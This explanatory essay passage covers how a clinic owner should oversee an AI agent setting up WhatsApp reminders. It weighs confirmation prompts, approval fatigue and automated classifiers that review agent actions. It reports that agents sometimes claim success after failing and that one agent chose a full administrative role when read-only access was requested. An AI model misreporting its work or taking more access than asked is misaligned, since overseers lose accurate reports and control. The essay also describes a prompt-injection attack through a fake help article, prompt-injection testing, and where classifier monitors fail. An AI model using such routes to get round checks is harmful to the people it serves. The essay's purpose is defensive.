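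The administrator check on Meta's WhatsApp server should similarly keep a stranger from using the server to change the clinic's settings. It can't stop an attack through the false help article, because that request comes from the real administrator's agent. It also can't stop an attacker who has already taken over her login through a support assistant, since the server would treat the attacker as the administrator.

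The owner can protect her login with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code, in addition to the password. Meta reports that the attackers could get into only Instagram accounts without it, and according to Krebs on Security, the attackers also said that their method failed against accounts that had it. Even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped them. The protection fails if a support agent can switch it off for anyone who asks, so a provider should require separate proof of identity for that change too.

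## When a person should confirm a step

If the clinic's owner had to confirm each new webhook address, she could stop the attack through the false help article, but only if she read the address and knew which one to expect. Otherwise, the confirmation adds little protection. Confirming steps also takes up time she hoped to save by delegating the work. If the agent asks about every step, she may stop reading the questions, so it has to choose when to ask.

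### Four moments to check

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee coding agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan together with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. The clinic's owner has a similar choice:

- Approve the whole task. She agrees to "set up WhatsApp reminders", perhaps with a budget, and selects an app on Meta's consent screen. This can catch the wrong job or the wrong app. It can't catch a mistake in anything the agent decides later.
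- Approve a plan. Before changing anything, the agent lists the hosting company it will use, the role it will give the booking software and how long the token will last. The owner can reject a poor choice while it costs nothing to change. But a plan can't include a callback URL that doesn't exist yet, and the agent may depart from the plan when something fails.
- Approve a single step. The agent shows her the phone number it is about to register and waits. This can catch a wrong value at the last moment. However, she sees the step without the others, so a request to open a hosting account looks reasonable even if it is the second one that afternoon.
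- Review afterwards. She can see what now exists, including a duplicate token. She can still correct a setting, but she can't recall a reminder that 40 patients have received.

Programmers seem to examine plans more closely than individual steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Part of the gap probably exists because a programmer may reject a sound plan when she wants something else. But plans also arrive less often and describe choices in ordinary language. The clinic's owner can judge a plan that says "the booking software will be able to send messages and nothing else", but she wouldn't understand the API request that sets this permission.

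### A rule for when to ask

Some steps need their own confirmation even if the owner has approved the plan. A simple rule is to ask when p × L × d > c, where p is the chance that the step is wrong, L is the loss if the agent goes ahead with a wrong step, d is the chance that the reviewer notices the error, and c is the cost of asking.

In an example with invented figures, the agent registers the clinic's live number incorrectly 1% of the time, each error costs the clinic 5,000 dollars in missed appointments and repairs, and the owner notices 60% of errors when asked to confirm. Asking then saves an average of 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.6, or 30 dollars. Across 1,000 such clinics, ten registrations would be wrong and the owners would stop six of them, saving 30,000 dollars. If each question takes two minutes of a person's time at 30 dollars an hour, the cost of asking, c, is one dollar per clinic, or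 1,000 dollars in total.

By contrast, the agent should draft a template without asking first. It might get the draft wrong 5% of the time, but a bad draft costs only about five dollars to fix if somebody sees the final wording before any patient does. Each question is worth 15 cents, and would save only 25 cents even if the owner noticed every error.

The table adds a case in between, buying a domain name, where a misspelling might mean reprinting $200 worth of appointment cards. The last column shows what happens if the owner habitually clicks "approve" and notices only one error in ten.

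| Step | Chance of error | Loss | Value of asking if d is 0.6 | Value of asking if d is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the live number | 1% | 5,000 dollars | 30 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Buy a domain name | 2% | 200 dollars | 2.40 dollars | 40 cents |
| Draft a template | 5% | 5 dollars | 15 cents | 2.5 cents |

If the owner approves out of habit, the domain question is no longer worth a dollar. The question about the live number is still worth a dollar, and would be as long as the owner noticed more than one error in 50. But the protection is much weaker, because nine of the ten wrong registrations now go ahead instead of four.

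The value of d also depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose the owner notices 60% of errors when the agent asks only about the live number, but 10% when it asks about all twelve steps of the WhatsApp setup. The eleven extra questions cost 11 dollars of her time and reduce the value of the most important question, the one about the live number, by 25 dollars. An agent's maker who adds a prompt as a precaution may therefore make the clinic less safe.

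Somebody also has to estimate p, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable because agents often report success after failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system was presumably better at showing which results were doubtful. An agent like that would ask the owner about a quarter fewer questions, even if it made just as many mistakes.

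An agent can stop after a set number of steps without needing the estimate, but the timing of its stops then doesn't depend on what is at stake. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that stopped after every tenth step would register the clinic's number at step five without asking the owner, and would first consult the owner while giving a system user access to the accounts.

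### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives the wrong answer if L includes only the clinic's own losses. When a wrong webhook address sends patients' messages to a stranger, the patients bear most of the harm, and the clinic may lose nothing if nobody finds out. The patients also had no say in the decision to use an agent. Whoever sets the threshold, the agent's maker or the provider, should count the patients' losses in full. The agent should then ask a person to confirm nearly any unfamiliar address.

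The rule also has to count a step as wrong whenever it creates more access than the task needs, even if the step works at first. For example, an admin token can send reminders on the day the agent creates it and lead to a loss only if someone steals or misuses it a year later.

The expected-value rule can also mislead a small business because it treats a 1% chance of losing 5,000 dollars the same as a certain loss of 50 dollars. A hospital chain can treat the two as equal, but a practice that would struggle to pay its staff after losing 5,000 dollars has reason to require confirmation more often than the rule suggests.

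Legal consent doesn't fit the rule, because the owner's agreement to a provider's terms would matter even if the agent never made an error. If the agent accepts them for her, the law may bind her to duties she doesn't know about. Similarly, only the clinic can say whether its patients have agreed to receive messages.

Instead of relying on a low threshold for asking, the agent can often reduce L when a step is risky. If it sends the first live reminders to only five patients, a wrong date leads to five phone calls. Under the rule, the agent may then not need to ask, even if it would have needed to before sending all 40 reminders together.

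### Do people read what they approve?

The most detailed published figures come from coding agents, which can ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure is 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a programmer who reads every command closely will still approve 97 in 100 if 97 are harmless.

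Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. According to a report by The Decoder on an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent even more freedom.

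Measuring d requires showing people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

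With those values of d, asking about the clinic's live number would be worth $8.50 early in a long session and $2.50 late in it. Asking would still be worthwhile by then, but the owner would miss most of the errors.

There are reasons to expect the owner to do better than the testers. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, while an owner registering her own practice's number has more reason to look. A well-designed setup also involves only a handful of questions, so she would never reach the fiftieth. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it offers the automated alternative. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they were professionals reviewing familiar kinds of commands.

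People still missed many defects in an academic experiment that gave them more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, about 39%.

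Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they found the defect. An "Are you sure?" prompt would probably help little in such cases, because people already feel confident.

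Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners only 16.7%, though there were just seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of agents didn't help. The clinic's owner is closer to a beginner on questions about system users, so a d of 0.6 is optimistic for technical steps. It may be pessimistic for other steps, since she knows details such as her own telephone number better than a programmer knows someone else's code.

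Seeing an agent fail can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks with an obvious defect that the checks caught. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

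The problem is older than AI agents. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" decades ago. She observed that once a machine does the routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people monitor automation less when it is reliable. Dhanorkar found that some developers have trouble reviewing an agent's code and treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. The clinic would be taking a similar shortcut if it treated a successful test message as proof that real reminders will go out.

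More detail doesn't necessarily help. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a computer-using agent through a long list of its steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. For the clinic, a good display might show three lines: the old value, the new value, and what will happen to patients' messages. The agent could also ask the owner to type the last four digits of the clinic's number before it shows the number it found, because she can't do that by reflex and a mismatch would be obvious.

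### What existing designs show the person

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only the information she is given. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) discusses automating the reviews that companies require before they buy or release software. It says that if the permitted material lacks a fact that the decision depends on, any reviewer, human or machine, must be able to ask for it or decline to decide. Three products from 2026 meet this requirement to different degrees.

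When an agent sets up Cloudflare through Stripe, Cloudflare requires a person only to accept its terms, add a payment method if one is missing, and grant access to any existing account. The agent may ask for other approvals "when necessary". The required prompts establish that the customer has accepted the terms and can be billed, but they aren't designed to show whether the agent spelled the domain name correctly or what its new API token can do. A new customer could complete them and still end up with a misspelled domain, even with a spending limit, if the purchase falls within it.

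Sumsub, the identity-checking company, lets agents do a much harder kind of setup. In June, Sumsub (2026) announced that an agent can read the written anti-money-laundering policy of a bank or similar firm and turn it into working settings, including the questions new customers must answer and the checks they must pass. These policies can run to many pages of country-by-country risk levels, scoring tables and exceptions. Sumsub says the agent does in minutes what could previously take days, and that sensitive actions happen in an isolated environment so that a human always reviews and approves changes to the configuration.

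The announcement doesn't describe what the reviewer sees, which affects whether she can catch mistakes. Suppose the policy gives a country 30 risk points and the agent enters 3. The settings would look normal and run without an error, but the firm would approve customers it had meant to examine. To catch this, the reviewer needs to see each setting next to the sentence of the policy it came from, and preferably a few test customers whose correct result she already knows. Checking a long policy that way could take hours. If she gets only a summary and an approval button, her approval mainly records who is to blame for a mistake. The reviewer is at least likely to be a compliance specialist who knows the subject well.

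Users of OpenAI's wallet for agents have a narrower decision to make, and they see most of the information they need to make it. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Those details should be enough for buying a sweater, since the buyer knows whether she wants it at that price. The scan also makes it harder for an agent to approve its own purchase than an emailed link would. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval leaves a record of what the user authorised.

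The clinic's owner would learn less from the same screen if she were buying a hosting plan. She could refuse an unexpected charge, but the merchant, item and total don't show how much access the plan's key will give its holder. OpenAI also warns that an approval doesn't confirm an order and tells users to check the merchant's own confirmation, so even someone buying a sweater needs to do some checking afterwards.

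Payment companies expect approvals of single purchases to be temporary. A Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that most agent purchases will need a person's approval at first, then asked readers to "imagine you do that a thousand times". The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. This makes sense for groceries, but the argument is weaker for setup, because a clinic opens its WhatsApp account once and someone there can spend a few minutes checking it. A web designer who sets up 50 clinics a year has to approve the same steps repeatedly, and will probably be doing so from habit by the tenth clinic.

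### Letting software approve instead

If people miss most dangerous requests, a second program could check each action in their place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks any action that simple rules haven't already cleared. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

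*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, where a separate agent approves or denies any action that would take the company's coding agent outside its protected workspace. These checks are also spreading to people who aren't programmers. In October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its paid plans. A clinic owner who uses Claude may therefore get few permission prompts unless she changes the setting.

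The strongest evidence in favour comes from the experiment with planted commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 143, of which the classifier had let through only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so the human prompts would have added very little.

Anthropic also gives an example close to the clinic's admin token. Someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected that the role went far beyond the request. A busy person might easily have approved the role, because the billing page would have opened with either one.

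Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The sessions were also graded by a model, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

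Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested auto mode against prompt injection. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This was mostly because the models were already hard to fool. With the safeguards off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

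The case against relies partly on Anthropic's own figures. Its earlier engineering post reports a test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. "Sort out our WhatsApp" is just as vague, and a classifier might treat it as permission to replace every existing template.

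Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it compared the classifier with people clicking through a long series of prompts, whereas the clinic could ask its owner four questions in total.

An automated check also lacks some of the facts. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the web pages and other results that the agent reads. This protects it from malicious text, but it also means the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the owner never mentioned a callback URL, the classifier can't determine whether the agent copied the address from her booking software or from the false help article. It also has no record that the clinic moved two years ago and changed its telephone number.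 The d of 0.89 doesn't apply to errors like these, because it comes from commands that were visibly dangerous.

Ordinary code may do better than a model when a rule can be stated exactly. Canale tested both on 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass a series of reviews. A conventional program succeeded in all 1,700 reviews. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of three language models, succeeded in 95% of individual reviews but got the whole series right for only 77% of projects. The weakest, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, scored 74% and 25% on the same two measures. The program's perfect score isn't surprising, since Canale gave it the rules and neatly organised facts. But some of the clinic's rules are just as exact, such as "the callback URL must be on our domain" or "the system user must be an employee".

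Canale shows that automating most cases can still increase total labour if the exceptions, corrections and maintenance take long enough. This burden looks small for the clinic. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a twelve-step setup would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and the agent could usually find another way without involving the owner.

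Under the rule for asking, a software check is worth running on every step, including the template draft, because it costs perhaps a fraction of a cent. The owner's time is worth more, and her attention fades as questions add up, so the agent should ask her only about things that she alone knows or that have consequences too serious to leave to a classifier.

### The clinic's steps, sorted

The table applies this to the reminders. It assumes that software checks run on everything and the owner has approved a plan before the agent makes any changes.

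| Who decides | Steps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, automatically | Read the current settings and save a copy | Changes nothing at the provider |
| The agent, automatically | Create the WhatsApp account, and draft and submit the template | Cheap to correct before any patient gets a message |
| The agent, automatically | Choose webhook events, and set a callback URL on a domain the owner has approved | Ordinary code can check the domain |
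| The agent, automatically | Create an employee system user for the clinic's account only | The plan already names the role and the account |
| The agent, automatically | Test everything with Meta's test number | Reaches no patients |
| The owner confirms | Register the live number and display name | High loss, and she knows the right answer |
| The owner confirms | Buy a domain or a paid plan | She can check the spelling and the price |
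| The owner confirms | Set a callback URL anywhere else | Patients would bear the harm |
| The owner confirms | Create a permanent token or an admin role | The access may outlast everyone's memory of it |
| The owner confirms | Delete or replace anything that existed before | The clinic may be unable to restore it |
| The owner confirms | Send the first reminders to real patients | Nobody can recall them |
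| The owner does it | Sign in, select the app and accept the terms | Access and legal consent are hers to give |
| The owner does it | Receive and enter the phone code | Shows that somebody at the clinic knows about the registration |
| The owner does it | Add a payment method and upload any business documents | The providers want these from her or an authorised colleague |
| The owner does it | Check that patients have opted in | Only the clinic can know |
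| The owner does it | Set passwords and two-factor authentication | Keeps control of the accounts away from the agent |

Whether a step needs confirmation can depend on other steps. The agent can submit the template without asking only because the owner will see its final wording, including the telephone number, before the first reminders go out. If a provider or the agent's maker removed that later confirmation, a mistake in the draft could reach every patient, so the agent would have to ask the owner to confirm the draft before submitting it. The agent can set the callback URL without asking only if the approved domain belongs to the clinic.

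In an ordinary setup, the owner would confirm about four things: the number, the domain, the token if it is permanent, and the first reminders. If each confirmation takes a dollar's worth of her attention, the total is four dollars. The agent should group the questions where it can, so that she answers the first three together between patients and the last one after the tests have passed. If she doesn't reply, the agent should wait. She may be with a patient, and delaying the reminders by a day does much less harm than registering the wrong number.
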